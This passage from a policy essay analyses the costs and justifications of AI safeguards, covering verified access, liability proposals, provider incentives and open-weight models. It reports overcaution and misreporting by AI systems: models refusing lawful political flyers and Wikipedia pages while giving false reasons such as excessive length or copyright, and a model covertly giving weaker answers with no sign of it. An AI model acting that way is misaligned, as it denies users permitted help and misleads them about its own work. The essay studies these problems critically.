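| Net gain | $2,820,000 | $1,000,000 |

Verification is the best option here, but the table leaves out the privacy that applicants give up. If applicants valued that privacy at more than about $228 each, open access would be better.

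Open access also becomes the better option if displacement exceeds about 79%, because the checks then mostly stop people who succeed elsewhere. The same is true if fewer than about 3,400 professionals get approval, with the other figures unchanged. A slow or fussy programme can therefore be worse than no restriction, even if it keeps out nearly every attacker.

The blanket block becomes the best choice once each added attack does more than $755,000 of harm, because the harm from four attacks then exceeds the approved professionals' total gain. This is the best argument for the caution over biology, where one mistaken approval might contribute to an epidemic. It supports starting with a few laboratories that have strong security, but not limiting access to them once the provider has evidence that the checks work.

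### Signs that verification is failing

A provider should publish the number of applications, approvals and withdrawals of access, and the median wait, broken down by type of applicant and region. It should look into any of these:

- The queue is longer than the work can wait. Two weeks may be fine for a planned test but is useless during a break-in.
- Approvals go almost entirely to large institutions, or small applicants start forms and abandon them.
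- Approved users still meet frequent blocks on the work they described.
- Rejected applicants succeed on a second attempt with the same evidence, which suggests that the decision depends on the reviewer.
- Applications fall while the safeguard stays as strict as before. Professionals may have moved to open-weight models, as techtipsy did.
- The provider never withdraws anyone's access. With thousands of approved users, it is more likely to be missing misuse than to have none.

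## Choosing who pays and preventing free riding among providers

Verified access places part of a safeguard's burden on professionals, who must spend time and provide documents. Someone else could bear that burden instead. The table lists seven candidates, and most safeguards burden several of them at once.

| Who pays | How | Best argument for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | Higher prices, weaker answers | Each person pays very little | Most cause no harm and get little of the protection |
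| Users of risky capabilities | Blocks, identity checks, fees | The cost stays close to the risk | Most are honest, and many do defensive work |
| Business customers | Keeping records, investigating flags | They know their own staff and contracts | Small firms can't do the work, and some would rather find nothing |
| Providers | Running safeguards, paying damages | They control the model | They may lose business to a rival that doesn't pay |
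| Wrongdoers | Damages, fines, prison | They are to blame | Most are hard to find and few could pay |
| Victims | The harm itself | Nobody has to administer anything | They can rarely see the risk coming |
| Taxpayers | Grants, public testing, police | Everyone gets some protection | Providers may spend less of their own money |

Wrongdoers should pay first, but they rarely cover much of the loss. If intruders each do $1 million of damage, police catch one in 50, and those caught can each pay $20,000, victims recover an average of $400 for every $1 million lost.

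Victims bear the loss when nobody does anything, and that is also a choice. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) makes this point about car accidents. A victim bears the loss because the state has freed the injurer from paying and would stop the victim's friends from taking compensation by force.

### Three rules applied to one false alarm

Suppose an engineer asks an AI for help reproducing a flaw in their own product, and a filter blocks the request, wasting $40 of the engineer's time. One in 10,000 such requests comes from an attacker who would use the answer to do $300,000 of harm, so answering does $30 of harm on average. The provider could run a second check for $5 that distinguishes engineers from attackers, or the engineer could supply documents for $15. (All these figures are invented.) Three well-known rules for dividing such costs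 give different reasons for choosing who pays.

In *The Economics of Welfare*, the economist Pigou considers paid services that incidentally harm outsiders, who can't make the provider compensate them. His examples include a landowner whose game preserve fills a neighbour's land with rabbits, and the drink trade, which makes extra police and prisons necessary. The private return on such a business is higher than its return to society, so people invest too much in it. The buyer and seller can't fix this by changing their contract, because the person harmed isn't part of it. The state can tax the activity instead. It can also pay a bounty for investments that benefit outsiders for free. One of Pigou's examples of such an investment is smoke prevention in factories, which resembles an AI safeguard.

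Under Pigou's rule, the attacker would pay the charge, or the provider would if nobody could find the attacker. In that case, the provider would pay an average of $30 for each such request it answered. But a regulator that charges providers only for harm should expect many false alarms. If blocking an engineer costs the provider only $1 in lost business, its cheapest option is to block everyone, which costs honest engineers $40 each to prevent $30 of harm. The provider would choose the $5 check only if each false alarm cost it more than $5, for example because it had to compensate the blocked engineer.

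Coase (1960) argues in *The Problem of Social Cost* that harm is reciprocal. Stopping A from harming B also harms A, so the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. In one example, a rancher's cattle eat a neighbouring farmer's crops, and adding a third steer destroys another $3 worth. If the rancher is liable, keeping the third steer costs him $3 in damages. If he isn't, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to give it up, so keeping it costs him $3 in lost income. He makes the same decision either way, and the law affects only which of them is richer. With four steers the damage reaches $10 a year, so a $9 fence becomes the better solution.

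The $5 check is like a fence that is cheap from the start. If bargaining were free, the engineer, the provider and all the potential victims would agree to use it, whoever initially had the legal right. But Coase calls free bargaining a very unrealistic assumption, because people have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone follows it. The engineer and the provider already have a contract, so they could agree on a price for the check, but nobody could negotiate with every stranger an unknown attacker might target, certainly not over $30. When bargaining costs this much, the initial legal rule tends to stay in place, so the choice of rule matters.

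Coase also considers government regulation and doing nothing as options. He thinks regulation is most likely to help when a harm such as smoke affects many people, but warns that officials will also enforce general rules in cases where they are clearly inappropriate. A false alarm from an AI safeguard is a small example of the same problem.

Calabresi and Melamed summarise Calabresi's rule for accidents, which puts the cost on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. Here that is the provider, which can run a second check for $5, so it should bear the $30 of expected harm if it answers without checking and the engineer's $40 loss if it blocks. When it is unclear who can avoid the cost most cheaply, they would charge whoever can most easily get the right party to act. That is probably also the provider, since it has a contract with every customer. If the second check turned out to cost $25, the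 provider could offer a discount to engineers who supplied documents.

This rule can fail when neither side knows the other's costs. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa's *Least-Cost Avoidance* shows that two parties who could each prevent an accident may then be unable to predict which of them a court will hold responsible. A provider and its business customer might each leave the search for stolen access keys to the other. A contract or law that names the responsible party in advance would avoid this.

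For most false alarms, these arguments favour charging the provider for both kinds of mistake. It sets the classifier's cut-off and can see more of the errors than anyone else. It will pass some of the cost on in higher prices, but that spreads the cost over all its users instead of leaving it with a few professions. The main exception is information that only a customer has, such as whether a penetration tester has a signed contract. Efficiency isn't the only consideration either. Calabresi and Melamed also count the distribution of wealth, which is a reason not to charge volunteer software maintainers even if they could avoid the cost cheaply. (The moral objections to burdening innocent people are a separate matter, taken up in the next section.)

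### Why carelessness can pay

Charging one provider works badly if its rival isn't charged. Suppose two providers, A and B, each decide whether to be careful. A careful provider pays for safeguards and loses some customers to a careless rival. Each careless provider does 6 units of harm to third parties.

| A | B | A earns | B earns | Harm to third parties | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
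| Careful | Careful | 9 | 9 | 0 | 18 |
| Careful | Careless | 7 | 12 | 6 | 13 |
| Careless | Careful | 12 | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Careless | Careless | 10 | 10 | 12 | 8 |

If B is careful, A earns 12 by being careless and 9 by being careful. If B is careless, A earns 10 by being careless and 7 by being careful. Either way, A earns 3 more by being careless, and the same is true for B. So both are careless, and total welfare is 8 instead of 18.

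This is worse than the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would gain by cooperating. Here, each provider earns 10 when both are careless and only 9 when both are careful. Even a perfectly enforced agreement to be careful would leave both poorer, because all the benefit goes to third parties.

A charge $c$ on each careless provider changes the choice if

$$12 - c < 9 \quad \text{and} \quad 10 - c < 7$$

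Both conditions require $c > 3$. With a charge of 4, a careless provider earns 8 if its rival is careful, when being careful would earn it 9, and 6 if its rival is careless, when being careful would earn it 7. Both providers therefore choose care, and neither pays the charge. The charge can be less than the full harm of 6, but its expected value must exceed 3. If courts award the full 6 but victims win only 40% of the time, the expected charge is 2.4 and carelessness is still more profitable. Victims would have to win more than half the time for the expected charge to exceed 3.

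The game also assumes that a careless provider does the same amount of harm whatever its rival does. If attackers move to the careless provider, the careful one gives up 3 and may protect hardly anyone.

### Does the market already reward care?

Several decisions by real providers resemble the game. Anthropic relaxed its data-retention rule within weeks of OpenAI announcing an alternative, and OpenAI held back its text watermark until Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act required its rivals to mark their output too.

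Some companies take costly precautions that the law doesn't require, which suggests that carelessness isn't always profitable. Bengio and colleagues report that most risk management was still voluntary at the start of 2026, yet 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks during 2025. These frameworks are weak evidence of care because a framework costs little to publish. Stronger evidence is that several companies added costly safeguards to new models that year because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

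One explanation is that careless providers lose business buyers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one provider sells a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. When the chatbot insults someone or gives bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a penalty. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then negotiates a fee with each firm, and each firm can add its own safety training before competing for customers. The provider doesn't pay for accidents, but it can charge more for a safer model.

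Each firm has a target level of safety, $k_m$, and makes up whatever the provider leaves undone:

$$k = \max(0,\ k_m - n^{\rho})$$

Here $k$ is the number of training examples the firm adds and $n$ is the number the provider supplies. The exponent $\rho$ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general examples are less useful to a firm than its own. If the target is 100 and $\rho$ is 0.5, then 2,500 examples from the provider count as 50, and the firm adds another 50. If the provider supplies 10,000, they count as 100 and the firm adds none.

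Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider, however, may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full value its safety work creates for the firms. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more safety work, but they don't because each negotiates its own fee. Flat subscription fees encourage the provider to invest more than per-token fees do.

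This supports the idea that care can be profitable, but only when the accident harms the buyer. A travel agency loses customers if its chatbot insults them, but loses nothing if a criminal uses the same underlying model to break into a hospital. Tsoy's main analysis also has only one provider, so no rival can undercut it, and it leaves out catastrophic risks. Because the analysis is theoretical and uses no data, it doesn't test the assumption that carelessness earns a provider 3 more than care, though it does suggest that the figure should be lower for harms that business customers feel.

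Business buyers can also weaken a safeguard that mainly protects strangers, as they did with Fable 5's retention rule.

Concern for reputation motivates companies most when people can see the harm and trace it to a company. People knew that Grok had made its sexualised images of real people, but they can't tell from a well-written scam letter which model wrote it, so the letter doesn't damage the reputation of the model's maker.

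How much providers fear lawsuits depends on what victims can prove. Someone who sues for negligence generally has to show that the provider failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. Causation is harder to prove when a criminal's deliberate act came between the failure and the loss. Lawsuits therefore probably give providers more reason to prevent a model's own mistakes than to guard against misuse.

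### Comparing the remedies

If the market doesn't reward care enough, governments and companies can change the incentives in several ways.

| Remedy | Who pays first | Effect on the gain from carelessness | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common legal duties | Every provider the law covers | Removes it if the expected penalty is high enough | Providers produce more paperwork, but harm doesn't fall |
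| Liability | Providers whose models cause harm | Removes it if victims win often enough | Victims can't identify the model or prove their case |
| Shared classifiers and threat data | Members of the scheme | Reduces it by making care cheaper | Members use the data but add little |
| Public funding | Taxpayers | Reduces it by making care cheaper | Providers cut their own safety spending |
| Voluntary agreements | Companies that sign | Mostly leaves it in place | Companies drop a promise when a rival gains ground |

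**Common legal duties** put similar costs on every rival. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that in September US senators were considering a duty of care under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the draft would override state AI laws. Such a duty could cover misuse by users, since a filter against attackers might well count as a reasonable step.

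In a letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026), a group of campaign organisations asks for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and continued freedom for states to add stricter rules. The last request matters for free riding because a weak federal law that replaced strict state rules would equalise the burden on providers by lowering it for all of them.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer proposals, none of which is law: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. Each would leave stronger state laws in place and create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones. MONITOR would require approval before release, while FRONTIER is the least prescriptive. All three could deal with misuse indirectly, by keeping a model off the market because of what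 users might do with it.

The state laws now in force or about to start mostly require openness. From 1 January 2027, New York's law will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, so the fine alone would rarely outweigh a real commercial gain from carelessness.

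A common duty can also burden small providers more than large ones. If compliance costs $5 million a year, it takes 0.05% of the revenue of a company that brings in $10 billion, and half the revenue of one that brings in $10 million. Exempting small providers removes this burden but lets attackers switch to them. A better approach is to base the duty on what a model can do and help small providers pay for compliance.

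**Liability** makes a provider pay after harm occurs. Two Democrats and a Republican outlined the draft SAFE AI Act in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, such as when an agent breaks into a website while doing a harmless task. As Hashim and colleagues describe the clause, it wouldn't clearly cover cases where a user deliberately asks for help with a break-in.

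The draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when AI agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It too seems aimed more at what agents do than at users who ask a chatbot for criminal advice. The EU withdrew a planned directive on AI liability. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the resulting gaps, including the difficulty of dividing responsibility between the companies that build a model and those that use it.

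A model bill from the campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) comes closest to covering misuse. It would make developers of frontier models pay for catastrophic harm even if the victim can't prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. A developer could therefore be liable even if a person had directed the attack. The bill's summary by the Future of Life Institute (2026) exempts business customers and end users from this liability and cancels contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's losses. This would stop a provider from quietly passing the formal burden to a small company. (The attacker would still be liable under ordinary law.)

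The group's alternative, a product liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), treats frontier developers as manufacturers. Courts would consider the quality of a model's controls and testing when deciding whether the model was defective, so weak protection against misuse could count against the developer. The bill would also allow joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect full damages from any one of the responsible companies. If a bankrupt app maker and a rich model provider were jointly responsible for $1 million of harm, the provider could have to pay it all.

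The RISE Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2025, takes the opposite approach. According to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025), the act would protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how they trained and specified their models. The disclosures might help customers choose safer models. But a developer could disclose all this and still be careless, and in the two-provider game, a shield that cuts the expected charge from 4 to 2 would make carelessness profitable again.

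Liability suits some harms better than others. Calabresi and Melamed distinguish rights that others can take only with the holder's agreement, rights that others can override if they pay damages, and rights that nobody may sell. Intimate images fit the first type, because the person shown can give or refuse consent. Many software intrusions fit the second, since nobody can ask every potential victim beforehand but a court can estimate the loss. Epidemics fit the third, because a provider shouldn't be able to buy the right to risk one. Rules that apply before release also protect people better than damages when the harm exceeds what the provider can pay. If a company worth $50 billion causes $500 billion of harm, it can pay for at most a tenth.

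Providers can spend less on safeguards by sharing classifiers and threat data. If ten providers each spend $20 million on a classifier for the same subject, the total is $200 million. Building one together would cost them $2 million each, though adapting it to ten different models would use up some of the savings. Shared threat data could also help one provider recognise an attacker whom another had banned.

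Rivals may worry that such cooperation breaks competition law. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a draft that would extend an existing law until 2035 so that companies could share information about cyber threats without that worry. The extension wouldn't stop companies from free riding, so a sharing scheme should give full access only to those that contribute. Sharing also spreads mistakes. A jailbreak that works on one provider may work on all of them, and a biologist wrongly blocked by one classifier may have no other provider to turn to. Providers that share decisions about accounts therefore need a joint way to correct them.

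**Public funding** is what Pigou called a bounty. In the game, paying each careful provider more than 3 would make both careful and prevent 12 units of harm, at a cost to taxpayers of a little over 6. But the government would also be paying any provider that would have been careful anyway. Money can also be wasted if business customers already add their own safety training. In Tsoy's analysis, a subsidy to the provider then mostly replaces the customers' work, and overall safety doesn't rise until the provider's share exceeds the customers' target. Public money is probably better spent on things that no single company would pay for, such as independent tests.

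**Voluntary agreements** are quick and don't need a new law. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX as the six companies that agreed. No Chinese provider is among them. An audit may show who is breaking a promise, but the game suggests that companies will keep an expensive promise only while customers, the public or the government pressure them to.

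Regulators shouldn't assume that the provider with the strictest safeguards will support the strictest law, even though a provider that is careful alone earns 7 and would earn 9 if its rival had to be careful too. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a draft federal bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. This is an opinion piece about a leaked draft, and a company could sincerely want common rules while distrusting a regulator's power to block its products.

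The best combination is probably a common duty for the most severe harms and liability for smaller harms that victims can trace. The duty should include a limit on false alarms or compensation for them. Otherwise, providers will meet it by blocking too much.

### Why open-weight models weaken every remedy

All these remedies work better when a provider runs the model. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can enforce a new duty on every copy, and the developer may be in another country. Users can leave out a shared classifier, and no company sees the conversations that would produce threat data. Public funding can improve the model before release, but people can alter it afterwards, and voluntary agreements don't bind those who never signed them.

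Assigning liability for an altered copy of a model is difficult. The product liability bill would stop treating the original developer as the manufacturer once somebody else had substantially changed the model. A victim might then be able to sue only an anonymous person who removed the refusals and has no money. The strict liability bill would hold the original developer liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any later version for five years after release. This would give the victim someone to sue, but it could lead developers to stop releasing models that defenders and people with private data rely on.

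Open-weight models also reduce how much harm other providers can prevent by taking care. In the game, mutual care costs the two providers 2 in total and prevents 12 of harm. If 60% of that harm is displaced to open-weight models, care prevents only 4.8, which still exceeds the cost of 2. Once displacement passes about 83%, care prevents less harm than it costs.

Setting the right charge also becomes harder. With 60% displacement, each careless provider adds only 2.4 of harm but still gains 3, so a court that charged exactly 2.4 would leave carelessness profitable. Care would still be worthwhile for society, because only 1 of the gain is a real saving and the other 2 comes out of the rival's earnings. A common duty can deal with this better than damages, as long as open-weight models haven't made the protection worthless.

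### Paying before release, in the model itself

A developer can also impose some of a safeguard's burden before anyone downloads the model, by making the model less capable. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed cyberattack material from the model's training, and that the model scored 81% on a hacking test instead of 90.5%. This doubled its shortfall from a perfect score, from 9.5 points to 19.

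All users share this loss of capability, but it affects penetration testers most. They can't regain the missing skill by proving their identity, as they might with verified access. On the other hand, nobody has to read their conversations, and no classifier interrupts their other work. The loss also stays with the model when people download it, whereas they can remove trained refusals.

The protection may be small. The previous Kimi model scored 33% on the same test, so Moonshot still released a far more capable hacking tool than its last one. It is also unclear from the score whether the lost 9.5 points include the skills that real intruders need most. The decision does suggest that a company will sometimes give up some capability to protect third parties, although Moonshot may have judged that few customers would notice. A security firm or a well-equipped criminal that needs the missing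 skills could try to restore them by training its own copy.

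## Consent, disclosure and appeal

It may be efficient to place a burden on the people who can most easily avoid it, but that doesn't explain why a company may impose it on innocent people at all. The engineer with the one-line fix and the biologist who can't use the best model for work did nothing wrong.

A company can reply that it needn't sell anything it doesn't want to. That is a fair answer to a stranger who demands help with exploits, but a weaker one when a customer has paid for one model and gets answers from another, or when every good provider has the same rule. For a better answer, the company can argue that the safeguard prevents harm, that users agreed to it, that users owe it to each other, or that they get the same protection in return.

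### Four justifications for the burden

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict people against their will only to prevent harm to others. This harm principle seems to favour safeguards that protect third parties, but those safeguards also restrict the honest engineer, who isn't harming anyone. Mill recognised this difficulty with poisons, which people buy for useful purposes as well as for murder, so any restriction aimed at murderers also burdens everyone else. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would always make poison expensive for legitimate buyers and sometimes make it impossible to get. He preferred that sellers record who bought the poison, how much and why.

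The register of poison sales that Mill proposed in *On Liberty* is more like misuse monitoring than refusal, because honest buyers still get the product. A register works less well for harms that nobody can punish or repair afterwards, such as an epidemic. The harm principle can therefore justify placing a burden on innocent people, but only the lightest one that works.

Consent, the simplest justification, means little unless users know what they are agreeing to and can reasonably refuse. Users accept terms of service when they sign up, but few read them, and the provider can retune a classifier long afterward. An engineer whose employer allows only one model can't easily refuse, and a single subscriber can't hold out for better terms the way the banks did over data retention.

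A third argument appeals to fair play. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955) that when people restrict their own freedom under common rules, those who benefit owe them the same restraint. On this view, the engineer should put up with the filter because other users also put up with it, which keeps intruders out of the engineer's own systems.

Robert Nozick argued against this principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, your neighbours start a public address system, and each resident spends one day a year playing records and telling stories on it. Nozick thought that even if you have enjoyed listening, you don't have to give up a day when your turn comes, because people can't create an obligation by giving you something you never asked for. Protection from other people's misuse of AI is similar, since the engineer gets it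 without asking and would still get it after cancelling the subscription.

John Rawls had already limited the principle in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to fair schemes whose benefits people have voluntarily accepted. This limit avoids Nozick's objection, but it also excludes most users of AI, who agreed to use a chatbot rather than to join a scheme of mutual protection. A defender could reply that almost everybody would choose protection from an epidemic if asked, though they might not choose protection for a neighbour's records. This reply works better for a bioweapons filter than for a watermark. In either case, the company wrote the rules and profits from the product, so it is hard to call the arrangement a joint enterprise among users.

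Reciprocity can apply to people who never joined a scheme. Every user is a third party to everyone else's use, and other people's prompts could endanger the engineer's bank account or hospital, so a small burden in return for similar protection seems fair. But suppose a safeguard gives each user $5 of protection a year and costs most of them $2 in lost time, but costs a biologist $3,000. Most users gain $3 overall, while the biologist loses $2,995 despite posing no more risk than they do.

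Reciprocity is probably the best justification for everyday safeguards, as long as the provider reduces or compensates for unusually large burdens. For rare catastrophic harms, the harm principle is enough to justify even a very unequal burden, unless a lighter measure would avoid that burden.

### Third parties have not consented either

Removing a safeguard also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. A patient whose hospital loses its records in a cyberattack hasn't accepted any AI provider's terms and can't avoid the risk by canceling a subscription. If a lack of consent ruled out every burden on users, it would also rule out releasing a model that could harm strangers.

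Users at least have ways to complain. In June, AI researchers got Anthropic to change a safeguard within about two days. Potential victims seldom know they are at risk until something happens, so they can't organise in advance. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* describes an appeal process that requires people to log in with their banned account. That makes sense for someone contesting a ban, but a stranger harmed because the company failed to ban somebody can't use the process.

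A provider could set up a panel to represent likely victims. Its members might include hospital security staff and people from groups that help those whose images have been faked. The panel would see the figures for missed harm as well as false alarms, and the provider would have to answer its objections in writing. A panel is quicker than a regulator, but the provider would probably choose its members. A regulator can represent a wider public. Either arrangement is failing if customers' complaints regularly change the product and outsiders' objections never do.

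### The safeguard that Fable 5 users couldn't see

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 had a safeguard users couldn't see. The disclosure was on page 13 of the 319-page system card, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* points out. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but Willison (2026) preserved the original wording in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

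The safeguard limited help with developing frontier language models. Anthropic's examples were the software for a model's first and largest stage of training, the systems that spread training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. The safeguard didn't cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, where the safeguards were visible from the start.

According to the original text, Fable itself answered with its abilities reduced, rather than being secretly switched for a weaker model. Anthropic's listed methods included changing the prompt, pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, and adding a small set of retrained parameters. The user would get a worse answer than Fable could have given, with no sign that its abilities had been reduced.

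Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The burden on those organisations is again much heavier than the average. If each sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would affect roughly 30% or more of it. If each sent ten times the average, the limits would still affect about 3%.

Anthropic explains in the revised system card that it worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without matching safeguards. It admits that it is unsure how severe this risk is, and notes that using Claude to develop competing models already breaks its terms. Elsewhere in the card, it calls the first version its "competitive use safeguards". The name makes it harder to accept that the public was the only intended beneficiary, though it doesn't prove that the motive was commercial.

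Many critics objected more to the secrecy than to the limit. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, a commentary on LessWrong, accepts that Anthropic may decline to help rivals build frontier models, even for partly competitive reasons, but calls hiding the limit a serious mistake. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that Anthropic had the right to use visible filters but treats the hidden one as damaging. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, who feared that the limits would hold back people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic said its classifiers were narrow and shouldn't affect most AI research.

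*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) makes the best argument against hiding the limit. Ready runs a small travel app and trains some of its AI components. If Claude gave bad advice about one of them, Ready couldn't tell whether the model was confused, the problem had no solution or a hidden limit had taken effect. This objection holds even if the safeguard never affected Ready's work, because users who know that hidden limits exist have a reason to doubt every poor answer on a related subject.

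Anthropic's defence might be that it had published the policy. But a general warning doesn't tell users which answers to distrust or appeal against.

*Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reports that ClaudeDevs, Anthropic's account for developers, apologised on 11 June and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Business customers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusal altogether.

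A safeguard can be officially visible and still give users incomplete notice. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded switches to Opus in a separate log event rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

### Whether visible safeguards need more false alarms

Anthropic warns that visible safeguards would cause more false alarms because users can probe them. This reasoning is sound but incomplete. Suppose every request a provider wants to stop scores at least 80 out of 100 on its classifier, and people who see each decision can learn to lower their scores by 20 points. If the classifier is hidden, the provider can set the cut-off at 80. Making it visible forces the provider to lower the cut-off to 60, which also blocks every harmless request that scores between 60 and 80.

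But hiding the decision is less effective against the people this safeguard was meant to stop. A rival laboratory has experts who can compare Fable's answers with another model's or test them directly, which a small company is less able to do. Anthropic had also announced the policy, so serious rivals knew to look. And it had made its cyber and biology safeguards visible from the start, even though attackers have strong reasons to probe those too.

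The claim is also based on the number of false alarms, not how much harm each one does. Suppose a hidden safeguard wrongly weakens 10 answers a week and a visible one wrongly blocks 50. If each block wastes five minutes and each weakened answer leads an engineer to spend two hours looking for a bug that doesn't exist, the visible safeguard wastes 250 minutes a week and the hidden one wastes 1,200. The hidden safeguard would waste less time only if the visible one caused more than 24 times as many false alarms.

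Users also couldn't report mistakes they couldn't see, so a lack of complaints about the hidden version would prove little. The best test would be to give an outside auditor the error rates for both versions. If the visible version turned out to help attackers a lot, a provider could instead tell users at the end of each day that it had limited some of their answers. That would give attackers less precise feedback while still warning honest users to check their work.

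### Whether the stated reason is true

Notice is more useful when it comes with an accurate reason. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 language models and classified the replies. The models refused 77% of the time. They gave an ethical reason, such as the harm the request might do, in 70% of those refusals, no reason in 23%, a company policy or rule in only 6%, and an inability to help in 1%.

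Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from early 2024 apologised in over 90% of refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer. Even on suicide or self-harm, about 40% of refusals expressed moral disapproval, which could add to the shame of someone already in distress.

An ethical reason for a refusal faults the user's request, while a policy reason cites a rule. All the prompts in this study were harmful, so disapproval was often accurate. The results don't show how models respond to innocent requests, and Li and colleagues didn't test how users react. But moral disapproval of an engineer testing their own product would be insulting and false. A truthful message would be: "We block this for everyone without verified access because we can't tell defenders from intruders." Like other explanations, it would probably soften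 the refusal, and it points the engineer towards getting verified access.

The reasons a model gives for refusing can also be inconsistent with its behaviour. Dai and colleagues built a system that regularly prompted GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics. Excessive length was the stated reason for about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat the page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China partly for this reason, although it had repeated more than 380 longer pages. Models sometimes cited copyright too, even though Wikipedia's licence allows copying.

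The system also detected changes that OpenAI hadn't announced. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5 went from refusing none of the abortion pages to refusing two of them, or 20%. Each topic has at most ten pages, so a few more refusals can raise the rate sharply.

When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to repeat a page on the history of abortion, it refused 100 times out of 100. It never refused to repeat an unrelated page about skilled workers. Chance therefore doesn't explain the refusals, but the researchers had no equally thorough test from before the apparent change. They also couldn't tell whether OpenAI had changed its policy, which a dated public log of changes to safeguards would have shown.

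### When protecting others is a weak justification

Political speech is a hard case for safeguards because almost any criticism could upset or endanger somebody. In March, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies by asking each about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these actively enforce laws against criticising those in power (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The table gives refusal rates from the Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026).

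| Request | Places with permissive laws | Places with restrictive laws |
|---|---|---|
| A critical protest flyer or satirical limerick | 14% | 34% |
| A yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| A justification or satirical depiction of violence | 94% | 92% |

The Board sent its requests from Australia, so the restrictive laws didn't apply to the person asking. But Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when it refused to criticise the Thai king. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against the Saudi crown prince, in one case saying it couldn't make one about any specific political leader. But it made all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles.

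Some refusals mentioned danger to the people involved, which is a real concern because a protester in Saudi Arabia could go to prison. But the danger comes from the government, which benefits when nobody makes the flyer. A warning would protect protesters nearly as well and leave the decision to them.

The test can't show why the rates differ. With only five places in each group, something other than the law could explain part of the gap. Taiwan has strong protections for speech but still had the fifth-highest refusal rate for critical material. Companies may have trained models to avoid these subjects, or the models may have learned the pattern from their training data. Either way, the stated reasons were unreliable. The Board wants companies to tell users when a law, a policy or government pressure has affected an answer.

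Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, gave eight models 64 lawful but controversial prompts each. Refusals were less common than in the group's 2024 test, but the companies' usage policies were still vague. Every model except DeepSeek's was more willing to argue for a position in the abstract than to write a social media post about it. The group campaigns for free expression, and its test wasn't designed to measure any harm that refusals prevent. The group accepts that companies need safeguards against incitement and child sexual abuse material, but wants clear and proportionate limits.

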